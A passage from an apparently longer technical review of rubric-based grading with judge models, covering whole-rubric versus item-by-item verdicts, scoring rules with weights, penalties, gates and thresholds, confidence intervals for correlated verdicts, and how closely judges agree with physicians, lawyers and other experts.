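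However, the way Pan and colleagues built their 3,486 test cases favours separate calls. Four judge models first graded whole checklists in a single pass, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which the judges disagreed, so at least one whole-checklist verdict must have been wrong in every case. The judges then graded these criteria one at a time, and if they now agreed, their shared verdict became the correct label. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models read their arguments and gave their own verdicts, and the researchers kept the case if those two models agreed.

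So the correct labels came partly from the winning method. Human annotators checked 160 of the labels and agreed with 85% of them, which is reasonable for disputed cases but doesn't remove the problem. The result shows that separate calls can correct verdicts that go wrong in a long checklist, but not how often that happens on ordinary rubrics. Hard criteria can also remain hard when they are split up. On the cases that had needed the two reasoning models, GPT-4o scored 56%, where guessing would give 50%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 83%.

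*Prosa* provides stronger evidence for separate verdicts, although its judge gives them all in one call, receiving the full list of criteria and answering YES or NO to each. Three judges from different companies ranked 16 models this way, and also by giving each response a single score from 1 to 10. With the single score, the two judges that differed most gave only 7 models the same position. That number rose to 14 with YES/NO verdicts, and to all 16 after about a third of the criteria were removed.

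The perfect result is partly circular because the filter removed criteria based on the same three judges' verdicts on the same 16 models. One of its rules dropped criteria that the top two models failed and the bottom one passed. The unfiltered figure of 14 is fairer, and it is still twice the figure for a single score. Under the single score, the Gemini judge ranked a Gemini model first, while the other two judges ranked GPT-5.2 first. This suggests that a judge's own preferences have more influence when it has to weigh everything itself. However, judges can agree on a ranking that is wrong.

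The method is also cheap. Grading a new model on Prosa with Gemini 3 Flash takes 8,408 verdicts and costs about $2.10.

### RAND's comparison of five methods

In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues write that theory and experiments both suggest that checklists consistently outperform models trained to give a single score. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, came to a less favourable view of splitting. Working at RAND, a US research organisation, they compared five ways of grading with a judge model:

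- The judge receives the whole rubric in one prompt and returns one grade.
- A model first rewrites the rubric in more detail, and the judge then uses the new version.
- The judge checks an existing list of items, one call at a time, and the program adds up the points.
- OpenAI's o4-mini breaks an overall grading scale into weighted criteria, which RAND calls criteria decomposition.
- Software called DSPy adjusts the prompt automatically to reduce errors on synthetic examples.

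They used four datasets with expert grades: 235 essays by school students, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers to specialised biology questions, and 70 transcripts of AI agents trying to order DNA online. The responses to harmful requests were graded on how far the model complied. They measured the average distance between the judge's grade and the experts', as a fraction of the grading scale, so lower is better. The table compares the whole-rubric prompt with the two methods that split the grading, for four of the five judges.

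| Dataset | Method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | Whole rubric | 0.134 | 0.119 | 0.129 | 0.136 |
| Student essays | Decomposition | 0.136 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.180 |
| Harmful requests | Whole rubric | 0.098 | 0.105 | 0.146 | 0.133 |
| Harmful requests | Decomposition | 0.235 | 0.196 | 0.251 | 0.387 |
| Biology answers | Whole rubric | 0.120 | 0.131 | 0.175 | 0.263 |
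| Biology answers | Item by item | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.148 | 0.155 |
| DNA orders | Whole rubric | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.105 | 0.060 |
| DNA orders | Item by item | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.131 | 0.081 |

Putting the whole rubric in one prompt usually worked best. Rewriting the rubric and adjusting the prompt automatically gave small improvements in a few cases and large losses in others. Automatic adjustment raised GPT-4o's error on the essays from 0.119 to 0.333, perhaps because the prompt fitted the synthetic examples too closely.

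The decomposition results aren't evidence against checking key points like K1 to K4 separately. The experts gave each essay one overall mark from 1 to 6, using a scale that describes each level, and a judge with the whole rubric does the same task. Decomposition replaces that scale with two criteria, each with three parts, all chosen by o4-mini. Another program sets the weights using 85 synthetic essays. The extra error could come from poor criteria, poor weights or the splitting itself, and the experiment doesn't show which.

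The biology questions are a better test, because the experts wrote a list of up to 22 items for each question and graded the answers against it. Checking item by item cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0.263 to 0.155. It also helped GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with it. With only 48 answers, most of these differences are within the margin of error. The pattern is still plausible, because a weaker model is more likely to lose track of a long list, and the error of item-by-item checking fell as the lists got longer.

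On the DNA orders, checking item by item increased the error for every judge, possibly because the steps of an order depend on one another. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) draws on research into task difficulty to list what makes a grading prompt demanding: how many things the grader has to consider at once, how much they interact, and how ambiguous they are. Checking each item in a separate call reduces the number of things to consider at once, but it can make interactions harder to handle. On the ramp question, for example, K3 requires a valid link between speed, friction and distance, and a judge can assess that link more easily after checking the speed and the friction.

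RAND's judges date from 2024 and 2025, and none was a reasoning model. Newer judges should handle long lists better, which would further weaken the case for separate calls. Rao and Callison-Burch's results with 2026 models fit that expectation, although their rubrics were short.

All of these methods are cheap compared with human grading. GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays with the whole rubric in 10 seconds for about $0.19. A non-expert took about five hours and cost $300, and the non-experts' grades were on average further from the experts' grades than GPT-4.1's were.

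With a strong judge, a sensible default is to put the whole rubric in one call and ask for a verdict on every criterion. This keeps the verdicts auditable at roughly half the cost of a separate call for each criterion. Separate calls are worth trying when the judge is a small model and the rubric has many criteria.

### Splitting the response instead of the reference

A judge can also break the response into claims and check each one against the reference answer. This finds false claims but can miss omissions. If a response to the ramp question says only that v² = 2gh at the bottom and that the block slides 20 m, both claims are true, and the procedure doesn't prompt the judge to check whether the response addresses friction.

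In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026), judge models compared answers with a reference and labelled each one supported, partially supported or unsupported. For one dataset of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, Zhang created incomplete answers by keeping only the first half of the reference's answers. Everything kept was correct, but the rest was missing, so the right label was "partially supported".

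Some prompts told the judges to split the response into claims, and others told them to split the reference and check whether the response covered each part. A third kind gave them a short general rubric that included correctness and completeness, and told them not to split anything. The table shows the percentage of incomplete answers that each judge labelled correctly.

| Judge | Splitting the response | General rubric, no splitting | Splitting the reference |
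|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5 | 70.0 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0 | 46.5 | 87.0 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5 | 45.5 | 74.5 |

Judges were much better at noticing omissions when they used the whole rubric than when they split the response. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the main prompt for splitting the response didn't mention completeness. But in a smaller test with Opus 4.6, judging was no more accurate with a version of the prompt that did.

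Splitting the reference worked best, and it used only 28% to 29% more text than the general rubric. It is also the closest of the three methods to checking key points, because the judge looks for each part of the reference in the response. Zhang's results therefore support judging with a whole rubric over splitting the response, but not over checking a list of key points.

On common misconceptions, where the wrong answers contradict the reference, splitting the response was at least as accurate as the general rubric for every judge. A grader who cares about both kinds of error needs to check for missing content and for false claims, but judges asked to split both the reference and the response in one call did worse on the incomplete answers than those that split only the reference.

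The test also counts omissions as faults. Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted nine that the original labels counted as incomplete. One gave the date the US states ratified the 13th Amendment but left out its earlier passage, which the reference included. With the new labels, splitting the response beat the general rubric by one or two answers for every judge. Sixty answers labelled by one person are weak evidence, but they suggest that the best method depends on whether the evaluator wants a correct answer or a complete one.

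### What free-form judging captures

Free-form judging can capture qualities that nobody thought to put in a rubric. Research on long-form answers (a paragraph or more) suggests what some of those qualities are.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, paid experts in seven fields to choose the better of two answers and explain their choice. The experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. In a sample of 50 explanations, 36 mentioned factual accuracy, and completeness decided the choice in 12. The most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to understand, which a physicist's rubric would miss if it contained only K1 to K4.

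The overall preference also depends on who is judging. Xu and colleagues compared the experts' explanations with 50 that crowdworkers wrote for an earlier study. Only 20 of the crowdworkers' explanations mentioned accuracy. They more often cited brevity or specific detail, which the crowdworkers could judge without knowing the subject.

Even experts in the same field often disagreed. Agreement ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, on a version of kappa that allows for more than two graders. Xu and colleagues don't treat this as a failure by the experts, since one may care more about completeness and another about clarity. They recommend scoring such qualities separately, because an overall preference doesn't show which one decided it.

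A preference also doesn't show how good the preferred answer is. On a question about why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides, the expert chose an answer that covered hormones and environmental factors over one that offered a single theory, but added that both had missed genetics, a major cause. The recorded preference doesn't capture that omission, whereas grading with genetics as a key point would have shown that neither answer was complete.

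Judge models also struggle to compare answers of similar quality. In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues collected 7,323 pairs of long answers in English and Chinese, chosen to be similar in quality. Annotators listed the key information in a reference answer, checked how much of it each response contained, and could declare a tie. The judge models had the reference answer too, but no list of key points. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 61.7% of the English pairs and 53.2% of the Chinese ones. A rule based only on length reached 42.8% and 52.6%, nearly matching GPT-4o on the Chinese pairs.

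GPT-4o was the best of seven judges at recognising ties, but it identified only 9.2% of them in English and 14.6% in Chinese. These judges are now old, and Fan and colleagues chose the pairs to be difficult. Still, a judge that tends to pick a winner will prefer one response over another even when both contain the same information. With a list of key points, two responses that cover the same points get the same score, so the judge doesn't have to decide separately whether they tie.

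## Turning verdicts into a score

Once the checker has given a verdict on every criterion, the evaluator has to combine the verdicts into one number. Most rubric benchmarks use some version of this formula:

score = (points for criteria met − points for pitfalls committed) / (total points for all positive criteria)

A response that meets every criterion and avoids every pitfall scores 1. One that meets no criteria but avoids every pitfall scores 0, and one that meets no criteria and falls into a pitfall scores below 0. Pitfalls don't count in the denominator, so avoiding them earns no points.

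The evaluator still has to decide how many points each criterion is worth, whether to give partial credit, how many points to deduct for a pitfall, and whether scores can fall below zero. Some evaluators also set a pass mark or add a gate, which is a criterion that a response must meet to receive any points.

### The ramp question under four rules

On the ramp question, Response A meets all four key points. Response B, which reaches the right number using the wrong physics, meets K3 and K4. Response C uses the right physics but gets the number wrong, so it meets K1, K2 and K3.

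| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| K4, the final answer, counts double | 5/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| All four key points count equally | 4/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| K4 counts double, and a wrong final answer scores 0 | 5/5 | 3/5 | 0 |
| K4 counts double, and using a false physical relation costs 2 points | 5/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |

A gets full marks every time, but B and C can finish in either order or tie, depending on how the score is calculated from the same verdicts on K1 to K4.

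Each of these rules favours some responses over others. The gate suits an evaluator who needs a usable number, and the penalty suits one who wants to measure understanding. The penalty also counts the same errors against B twice. A gate can favour either response, depending on what it requires. If a response had to meet K1 and K2 to score at all, B would get 0 and C would keep its 3/5.

### Choosing weights

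Equal weights are the simplest choice, but they allow several minor criteria to outweigh an important one. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the question asks for the capital of France. A wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than a response that correctly answers Paris, because the heading and the closing each earn as much as the right answer. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem, since one good feature can earn points several times.

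The number of criteria on a topic also affects how much that topic counts. If an expert split K1 and K2 into two criteria each, the physics would count for more, even if nobody intended it to. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, avoids this by fixing the weight of each category. Its four criteria for model outputs and the executive summary share 4% of the score, and adding a fifth would leave that total unchanged.

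Yang and colleagues derive weights by having GPT-4.1 compare criteria in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, and pick the one that matters more for the question. If it picks the same criterion both times, that criterion should weigh a fixed multiple of the other. Otherwise the two should weigh the same. These ratios form a matrix whose principal eigenvector gives the weights. The weights match the ratios exactly if the comparisons are consistent and are a compromise if they conflict. On the ramp question, suppose GPT-4.1 judged K4 more important than each of the others and those three equally important. With a multiple of 2, the weights would be 1, 1, 1 and 2. One round of comparisons takes 12 calls for these four key points, but 870 for a rubric with 30 criteria.

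With the same criteria and verdicts, scoring with these weights identified the better of two responses more often than scoring with equal weights on all six benchmarks, but only by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. On RubricBench, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 79.5%. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, also kept the criteria and verdicts fixed. They started with importance ratings from 1 to 5, then tried grouping the criteria into a tree, giving correlated criteria less weight, or both. Accuracy changed by less than two points. None of their schemes included a gate or a penalty, which can change a score much more than reweighting can.

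### Partial credit

Suppose the checker gave B half marks on K1 and K2 because its formulas have the right form and only the constants are wrong. With K4 counting double, B would score 4/5 and overtake C. But the checker could also give C half marks on K4 for setting up the right division, and the two would tie again.

The method in *Judge Like Human Examiners* combines half marks with weights from 1 to 3. GPT-4o splits a reference answer into weighted scoring points and judges how well the response matches each one:

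coverage = sum of (match × weight) / sum of weights

A separate conflict score gives the weighted share of points that the response contradicts. B contradicts K1 and K2, and C contradicts K4. With the ramp weights and no half marks, both have a coverage of 3/5 and a conflict score of 2/5. A response that left out K1 and K2 without saying anything false would have the same coverage but a conflict score of 0.

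The rankings used as the standard came from GPT-4o, although the researchers describe their results as correlations with human annotations. GPT-4o ranked ten models' responses to each question, and the researchers compared the scores with these rankings, using three well-separated responses at a time. The average Spearman correlation, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, ranged from 0.34 to 0.88 across ten datasets. On every dataset, it was higher than the correlation for a checklist written without the reference answer. But GPT-4o also wrote the scoring points and graded the responses, so the correlations mainly show that its detailed scores agree with its overall rankings. Two PhD students agreed with more than 85% of the rankings in a sample, which is some indirect support for the scores, but the researchers don't report a correlation between the scores and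 human scores.

Half marks affected the correlation more than weights did. On the three datasets used for this test, equal weights lowered the correlation by 0.005 on two and raised it by 0.010 on the third. Counting half matches as full matches lowered it by 0.03 to 0.09.

A judge model can also give partial credit as a probability that the response meets the criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that this can give equally weighted criteria unequal influence on the total. Suppose meeting K1 raises the judge's score for it from 0.1 to 0.9, but meeting K2 raises its score only from 0.4 to 0.6. K1 then has four times as much influence as K2.

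### Negative scores in MA-Bench

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests models on mission analysis, the step in US military planning where staff define the problem before proposing a solution. A model reads ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and writes a brief. A judge model then checks the brief against a list of expert-written requirements and wrong moves, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. The ten scenarios have 1,257 of these items in total. Each requirement is worth 9, 5 or 2 points, and each wrong move subtracts 5 or 9.

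Take a small rubric with three requirements, worth 9, 5 and 2, and one wrong move that costs 9.

- A brief that meets the first two requirements and avoids the wrong move scores 14/16, or 0.875.
- A brief that meets all three but makes the wrong move scores (16 − 9)/16, or 0.44.
- A brief that only makes the wrong move scores −9/16, or −0.56.

MA-Bench allows negative scores because a floor at zero would hide the behaviour the penalties are meant to catch. With a floor, the third brief would score the same as a blank page. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also report the number of wrong moves separately, since one serious mistake can matter more to a commander than its points suggest. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest wrong moves, at 3.1 per brief, but came fifth overall because it left out more requirements than the leaders did.

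The heaviest penalties depend on some of the least reliable verdicts. The judge agreed with the majority of four human planners on 78% of a sample of verdicts, but on only 64% of those about the most serious wrong moves. The planners also agreed less with one another on wrong moves. The wording caused part of the problem, because "passing" one of these items meant that the brief had made the mistake.

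### Where to put the floor

An evaluator can apply a floor to each response's score or only to the final average. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), HealthBench's official scoring allows a single conversation to score below zero and applies the floor only to the average. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead gives pseudocode that raises every negative response score to zero before averaging.

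Suppose one model scores 0.6 and −0.4 on two conversations, and another scores 0.25 on both. If only the average is floored at zero, the second model leads by 0.25 to 0.1. Flooring each response's score instead puts the first model ahead by 0.3 to 0.25, because its harmful answer now scores the same as an empty one.

An evaluator can also penalise errors without writing pitfall criteria. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) distinguishes between leaving a point out and getting it wrong. On most of its dimensions, a response gets all of a criterion's points for meeting it, half for partly meeting it and none for an omission, and loses half for an error. With equal weights on the ramp question, B would get 1/4 and C 2.5/4. But this approach catches only errors about listed points, so a false claim that heavier blocks stop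 sooner wouldn't lower the score.

### Pass marks and coverage thresholds

A pass mark turns the score into a yes or no. FrontierScience, a benchmark of difficult science problems, counts a research answer as correct if it earns at least 7 of 10 points. With a 70% pass mark on the ramp question, C would pass under equal weights but fail if K4 counted double.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, give no credit below a threshold and increasing credit above it. Their benchmark has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 equally weighted criteria. If a response meets s criteria, it scores 0 when s is below 10, and otherwise:

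score = (s − 9) / 21

An answer that meets nine criteria therefore scores 0%, while meeting ten scores 4.8%, fifteen 28.6% and thirty 100%. This is more gradual than a simple pass mark of ten, where one disputed verdict could change a score from 0 to 100%.

To set the threshold, the researchers had physicians answer 285 of the cases and a separate group of physicians grade the answers. On average, the answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, which the researchers rounded to 10. The median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have scored zero. The threshold describes how much physicians typically write in response to these cases, and Zheng and colleagues say it isn't a universal standard of clinical safety.

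Zheng and colleagues report that scores fell by 19 to 22 points when they used the threshold instead of the plain share of criteria met. GPT-5.2, the best of the 11 models, dropped from 52.1% to 32.9%. They take this as evidence that many responses earn scattered points without reaching the threshold, but the formula alone would produce a drop of this size. If every GPT-5.2 response had met 52.1% of the criteria, or about 15.6 of 30, the model would have scored (15.6 − 9)/21, or about 32%, with no response below the threshold.

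The threshold is also meant to stop responses from scoring well just by meeting generic criteria, such as polite wording and disclaimers. Models met generic criteria 60.2% of the time and case-specific ones 38.8% of the time. In about half of the cases, a response could reach the threshold of ten on generic criteria alone, but only about 1% of the responses that reached it in those cases did so that way. The threshold didn't change the ranking of the 11 models.

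### Gates

A gate is stricter than a threshold because points elsewhere can't make up for failing it. Dhole and colleagues point out that a plain weighted sum can't express such a rule, since each criterion adds its points regardless of the others. KWBench gives zero to any response that fails a core criterion. *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares models on several medical benchmarks, reports that PhysicianBench counts a case as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint.

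Gates make sense when one failure ruins the whole response, as a fatal drug dose would, but they magnify the judge's errors. Suppose a judge recognises a met criterion 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. A perfect response would average 95% on a weighted sum of ten criteria, but it would pass all ten only 60% of the time.

### Averaging over items

HealthBench averages the scores of its conversations, so each conversation counts equally however many criteria it has. Pooling the points from all conversations instead would give longer rubrics more influence. If a model meets 4 of 4 key points on one question and 5 of 20 on another, its average score is 62.5%, but its pooled score is 9/24, or 37.5%. Averaging the scores of individual questions is usually better, because the length of a rubric is a poor measure of the question's importance.

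### Why a thousand verdicts aren't a thousand observations

A benchmark with 100 items and 12 criteria per item produces 1,200 verdicts for each model. The verdicts on one response tend to be correlated, so the margin of error can't be calculated as though these were 1,200 independent observations. For example, a solver who understands friction will probably meet both K2 and K3, and a model that refuses to answer meets neither.

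Verdicts on different criteria can be strongly dependent. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) fits a single quality level to each response, and this level explains 73% to 85% of what the verdict on one criterion reveals about the verdict on another. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), even the least related pair of the five rubric criteria has a correlation of 0.45, and the rubric probably measures only two or three underlying qualities.

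Changing the weights rarely changes the ranking of models, probably because a model that does well on some criteria usually does well on the rest. On MA-Bench, the weighted scores and the plain share of correct items gave nearly the same ranking of 20 models, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99.

The standard correction from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) describes, is called the design effect:

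design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

The design effect is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of criteria per item and ρ measures how alike the verdicts on one item are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of verdicts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent verdicts. If ρ is 0.3 and n is 12, the design effect is 4.3, so 1,200 verdicts are equivalent to about 279 independent ones. For a model that meets 60% of the criteria, this widens the 95% confidence interval from about ±2.8 points to ±5.7.

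Each added criterion helps less than the one before. With ρ at 0.3, an item is worth at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent verdicts, however long its rubric is, so an evaluator who wants a more precise score needs more questions.

In practice, an evaluator doesn't have to estimate ρ. The simplest solution is to calculate one score per item and treat the items as the observations:

standard error = standard deviation of the item scores / √(number of items)

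A 95% confidence interval is then the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a similar correction for groups of related questions, and the same reasoning applies to criteria graded on the same response. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 when Miller grouped the questions by passage instead of treating them as independent. Evaluators who estimate the interval by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the data, should likewise resample whole groups, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does.

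If the items come in groups, such as several questions about one patient, each group should count as one observation when calculating the score's interval. MA-Bench does this with its ten scenarios, which gives intervals of about ±0.08. Treating every item as independent would give about ±0.03 for a model that gets half of the 1,257 items right. The wider interval is more appropriate because one cause can affect many verdicts at once. For example, a content filter cut off every brief that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for a scenario with 147 items. That model's interval runs from 0.282 to 0.558.

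Even ±0.08 may be too narrow. *GYROval* warns that the usual corrections for grouped data underestimate the error when there are fewer than about 50 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that standard intervals, including those corrected for grouping, are unreliable on small benchmarks, and recommends a Bayesian method that models the groups directly.

Comparisons between two models can be more precise than their separate intervals suggest. If both models answered the same items, Miller advises taking the difference between their scores on each item and calculating the standard error of those differences. Items that are hard for both models then add less noise. If the two models' item scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Neighbouring models on MA-Bench have overlapping intervals, but all were tested on the same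 ten scenarios, so a paired comparison might still separate some of them.

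## How far verdicts agree with experts

To find out how often a judge model is wrong, evaluators compare its verdicts with those of experts on the same responses. Wrong verdicts can shift a score however many questions there are, and a confidence interval doesn't account for them, because it only shows how much the score might change with a different set of questions. Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match them.

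### Physicians grading HealthBench

HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations, shows how large this disagreement can be. Its criteria are worth between −10 and 10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?*, a response earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

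Physicians also checked responses against 34 criteria that apply to many of the conversations, and evaluators can test judge models against the physicians' verdicts. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed all 60,896 of these verdicts, which 186 physicians gave on 29,511 cases. A case is one criterion applied to one response. In 94% of cases, exactly two physicians gave a verdict.

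The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of their verdicts were "met", they would agree 65% of the time by chance (0.77² + 0.23²), so kappa is only about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas then broke down the variance in the verdicts. Differences in how easy the criteria were to meet explained 15.8% of it, and differences in how lenient the physicians were explained only 2.4%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

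Borgohain and Mariathas treat this remainder as noise in the physicians' judgement of particular cases, but it must also include real differences between responses. Verdicts should differ when one response clearly meets a criterion and another clearly doesn't, but the statistical model has no term for the response to capture this. The disagreement rate can be used to roughly separate the noise from the real differences. For yes/no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. So disagreement about the same response makes up around 60% of the total variance, and real differences between responses make up a little over 20%.

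It is hard to predict which cases will divide physicians. The criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Excluding the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 points, and no two medical specialties differed significantly. A model using features such as response length predicted disagreement slightly better than chance, and models using the full text did no better than chance.

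Missing context did affect how often graders disagreed. Physicians agreed on labels for the kind of uncertainty in some of the HealthBench conversations. The table shows how often the graders disagreed on 8,526 cases from these conversations.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

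Suppose a parent asks whether a dose is safe but doesn't give the child's weight. One physician may accept a careful general answer, while another may think the response should have asked for the weight. When the medical evidence is unsettled, physicians can still agree on whether a response says so, which may be why real uncertainty made no difference.

Even so, these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. The data can't show how much, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at borderline breast biopsies and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

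### What to expect of a judge

A judge model that makes no avoidable mistakes on these cases can agree with both physicians in the 77.5% where they agree, but with only one of them in the other 22.5%. Its average agreement with a single physician is therefore at most about 89% (77.5 + 22.5/2), so an evaluator who requires agreement close to 100% will reject every judge, even a perfect one.

In HealthBench, a judge that marks every criterion as met would agree with the physicians 77% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agree with each other. Raw agreement therefore can't be used to distinguish a good judge from a useless one here. HealthBench instead uses macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. The judge that marks everything as met would get about 0.87 on the first and 0 on the second, for a macro-F1 of 0.44.

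GPT-4.1, the benchmark's standard judge, scored 0.709 in OpenAI's tests. *Does the Citation Matter?* reports scores of 0.707 for GPT-4.1 against physicians and 0.681 for physicians against one another on a sample of 3,000 physician-graded examples.

This doesn't make GPT-4.1 a better grader than a physician. When two physicians grade the same answer, the mistakes and personal views of both can make them disagree, whereas a consistent judge and a physician differ mostly because of the physician's. A judge that only reproduced the typical physician's opinion would therefore agree with physicians more than they agree with each other, even if that opinion were wrong.

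A good average agreement can also come mainly from easy cases, so evaluators should report a judge's agreement separately for cases where the experts were unanimous and cases where they split. When two experts disagree, there is no majority to compare the judge with, so a third expert is worth adding. Evaluators can also reduce disagreement before grading starts by adding missing context to their questions, unless the question is meant to test whether the model asks for it.

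### Law, software and essays

Four studies from 2026 compared judge models with people in other fields.

- Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEXRUBRIC*, had three legal experts grade six models' answers to 50 questions on Chinese law. Each expert and the judge, Qwen3.6-27B, gave a yes/no verdict on every criterion.
- Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, collected 200 human verdicts on software tasks and compared them with three judge models. A typical criterion is whether a coding agent removed the old code after moving it elsewhere.
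- Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, had reviewers mark 45 solutions to German law exam cases out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. Three reviewers marked each solution without knowing who or what had written it.
- Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, used 631 short essays by German students of economics and medicine. Two to five trained raters had marked each one.

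| Study | What the graders decided | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Chinese law | Whether a response meets one criterion | 79.4%, kappa 0.59 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, software | Whether a response meets one criterion | Kappa 0.78, 0.84 and 0.88 for the three judges |
| Nagl and colleagues, German law | Whether a whole solution passes | Kappa 0.60 |
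| Baumartz and colleagues, essays | A yes/no verdict or a short rating on one criterion | No kappa; the best model could replace a rater on 91 of 103 criteria |

These figures don't show that judges are better at software than at law. Raghavendra and colleagues had three experts review their criteria and removed any that at least two of them found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. That is good practice, but graders are more likely to agree on the criteria that remain. The German figure concerns whole solutions, so marks of 49 and 51 count as a disagreement while marks of 55 and 95 don't. It also compares the judge with the average of three reviewers, which is steadier than a single expert's judgment, as used in the Chinese study.

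The kappas also depend on how evenly the verdicts were divided. Chance agreement was about 50% on the Chinese questions. If it had been 65%, as on HealthBench, the same 79.4% agreement would give a kappa of 0.42 instead of 0.59.

The essay result uses Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with any number of raters and with missing marks. Baumartz and colleagues replaced one rater with a model and recalculated alpha. With the best combination of model and prompt, alpha stayed the same or rose on 91 of the 103 criteria. This was often easy to achieve because the human raters agreed so little. Their alpha was only 0.04 on whether an essay about saving energy reached a clear conclusion. The researchers also tried at least 49 combinations on every task, so the best one may have done well partly by luck. The raters were student assistants and doctoral students rather than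 senior experts.

### Replacing a human grader

Nagl and colleagues also used the alternative annotator test to check whether a judge could replace a reviewer. For each reviewer, the test compares how closely that reviewer and the judge match the other reviewers' marks. The judge gets a small allowance because it is cheaper. It passes if it beats at least half of the reviewers by a statistically significant margin.

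In this study, the highest and lowest human marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average, so a judge could be fairly imprecise and still fall within the human range. On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini won against three of the five reviewers. With so few reviewers, the 95% confidence interval for its winning rate is 15% to 95%.

In another version of the test, the standard was the marks given by the person who had set the exam case. GPT-5.4-mini again won against three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, but against none on model-written ones. All six judges that Nagl and colleagues tried had a lower winning rate on model-written solutions than on human-written ones.

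This matters because benchmarks mostly use judge models to grade text written by other models. The judges in the essay study passed the same test on 90 of the 103 criteria, but students wrote all of those essays. Validating a judge on human-written answers isn't enough for a benchmark of language models.

### Agreement among judges

Expert labels are expensive, so evaluators often check one judge model against another. If several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear, and clarifying it should make them agree more. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether this also makes the judges agree more with people.

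The researchers used three Claude models, one GPT model and one Gemini model as judges. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, first split each rubric into separate criteria where necessary. The judges then graded development responses to show which criteria caused the most disagreement. The editor rewrote the most disputed criteria using the responses that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons for their verdicts. It had no access to human verdicts. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other criteria with the same instructions.

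The clearest result came from SummEval, a set of news summaries that three experts rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including coherence and relevance.

| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed criteria made the judges agree more with one another but not with the experts. The confidence interval for the change in tau runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so any improvement was small. Verdicts under the control rubric were slightly closer to the experts' verdicts, though the difference could be due to chance.

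In the ramp question, for example, Response A never mentions the bottom of the ramp, so judges might split on whether it meets the original wording of K1. If an editor reworded K1 to require an explicit statement about the bottom, all five judges would fail A and their agreement would rise, although a physicist would pass it. An evaluator can use disagreement among judges to find ambiguous criteria, but not to learn which reading the experts had in mind.

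The rewriting had no reliable effect on either kind of agreement for HealthBench or for a set of chat replies. This isn't surprising for HealthBench, where the editor rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria, and those 5 applied to 15% of the test cases.

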